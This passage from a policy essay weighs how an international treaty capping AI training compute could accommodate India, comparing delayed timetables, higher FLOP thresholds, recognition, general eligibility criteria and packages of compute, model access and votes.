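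Ranking countries by compute would also give them a reason to build more of it before each selection, which is at odds with the aim of a treaty meant to limit AI. The ability to inspect and test models might be a better measure, because everyone would benefit if countries competed to improve it.

Adding an IAEA-style rule to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give India a formal route to a seat on the treaty's council, but the United States and China would have to give up their exclusive control.

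### Three forms of exemption

An exemption would change what India has to do, whereas a seat would change who decides. It could take at least three forms, which might read like this in a treaty under which everyone else must stay below 10^24 FLOP:

1. A later timetable: "India shall apply the training limit five years after the other parties."
2. A higher threshold: "For training runs in India, the limit shall be 10^25 FLOP."
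3. Recognition in the top class: "India shall have the rights and duties of a state with advanced AI technology."

The later timetable has the best precedent, since India obtained one for refrigerants in the Kigali Amendment. But a five-year delay in AI could let a single developer build what the treaty forbids, whereas a few extra years of refrigerant use add only a little to a global total. If Indian training runs grew fourfold a year from about 10^24 FLOP, they would reach 10^27 by the end of the delay, a thousand times the limit.

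Delays would do much less harm if they applied to paperwork and institutions. India could have several years to set up a regulator, register smaller clusters or train inspectors, while the cap applied to it from the first day.

The higher threshold gives India a smaller and more predictable advantage. At the same growth rate, a threshold ten times higher is worth about 20 months of progress. But foreign companies would want to use the higher threshold too. An American company that had reached its limit at home could rent GPUs in Mumbai. The treaty would have to either restrict the exemption to Indian developers, which would start arguments about ownership, or limit the number of large training runs that India could host each year.

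Recognition could take many forms. Other countries would give up very little by offering India a flattering phrase like the one Bush used in 2005. They would give up much more by letting India share the veto over medium-sized training runs that the draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China. Approvals would be slower, and every other country would have a third government to satisfy.

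India might still prefer top-class status, because it would treat India as an equal, at least of the United States and China, rather than as a country that needs help or extra time, as a later timetable or a higher threshold would. But every country outside the top class could then make the same complaint about India that Jaswant Singh made about the nuclear powers in 1998.

### If other countries ask for the same

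One objection to an exemption is that other countries would ask for one too. Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could each claim to be a large or ambitious country that came late to AI. If ten countries could train models at 10 times the general limit, the higher number would in effect be the limit. India's nuclear waiver made it harder for the United States to object to China's reactor sales to Pakistan.

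The usual reply is to write a general criterion and name no country. The original Montreal Protocol did this by giving extra time to any developing country that used little of the restricted chemicals per person. An AI treaty could offer a higher threshold to any country that met conditions such as these:

- It has never trained a model above a certain size.
- An independent review has approved its national regulator.
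- It accepts inspection of all its large data centres.
- It has a clean record of controlling sensitive exports.

Applicants would have to meet these conditions, so an exemption would also bring more countries under inspection. The ozone treaty's per-person test would be a mistake for AI, because the danger from a model depends on the total compute used to train it. India has so many people that it could run enormous data centres and still have little compute per person.

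A general criterion would be better for the treaty than an exception naming India, but it wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because diplomats can write one that only a single country meets. It would also bring India less prestige. A fair rule could give India more training compute but also let Pakistan qualify, as the criteria China wanted for the Nuclear Suppliers Group might have.

### Which offers fit together

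The offers address different Indian concerns. Shared compute and model access provide resources India needs, a seat gives it a say in decisions, and recognition or a common rule would meet its demand for equality.

| Offer | What it answers | Cost to other countries | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional GPU pool | Need, though more for India's neighbours | A few billion dollars | The chips stand idle or are too few to matter |
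| Guaranteed access to frontier models | Need | Suppliers lose some control | A government orders a cut-off anyway |
| A share in a joint laboratory | Need and voice | Leading companies give up their monopoly | The host country takes it over |
| A vote on thresholds | Voice | Slower decisions | The majority overrules India |
| A veto on thresholds | Voice and equality | Anyone with a veto can freeze the cap | The cap becomes useless |
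| A later timetable | Need | Potentially a forbidden model | India passes the limit before the delay ends |
| A higher threshold | Need | More large training runs to inspect | Foreign developers move to India |
| Top-class recognition | Equality for India | Resentment, and perhaps another veto | The title brings no rights |

If a treaty sets a high threshold, the most coherent package for India is a vote on changing the threshold together with guaranteed access to models. India could go on building models for some years without an exemption, and the vote would protect it later, when its developers got close to the threshold. Other countries would give up relatively little, and an Indian government could truthfully tell voters that the rule was the same for everyone.

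A treaty with a low cap would have to offer India more, because India would have to stop scaling almost at once. Guaranteed access alone would leave it dependent on the companies whose models it had agreed not to match. A share in a joint laboratory would give it a part in whatever frontier work continued, and the right to keep copies of approved models would protect it if the laboratory failed. India would still want a say in setting the cap, which the rule of two majorities could provide. The United States and China would have to give up so much control that it is hard to imagine them agreeing unless a serious accident happened first.

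Money and extra time work well together for administrative duties, as they did in the ozone treaty. A fund could pay for India's inspectors and testing laboratories, while a later deadline would give India time to train the staff. Combining extra chips with a higher threshold makes less sense because it would speed up the training the treaty is meant to slow. A veto also fits poorly with any cap that has to fall every year.

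India would find it hard to seek recognition as a leading AI power while asking for aid as a developing country. There is some truth in both descriptions, but other governments would ask why a country that helped judge their training runs also needed their money and a longer deadline. India would have a stronger case if it offered to contribute, for example by hosting a compute pool for its neighbours on the terms it wants from its own suppliers.
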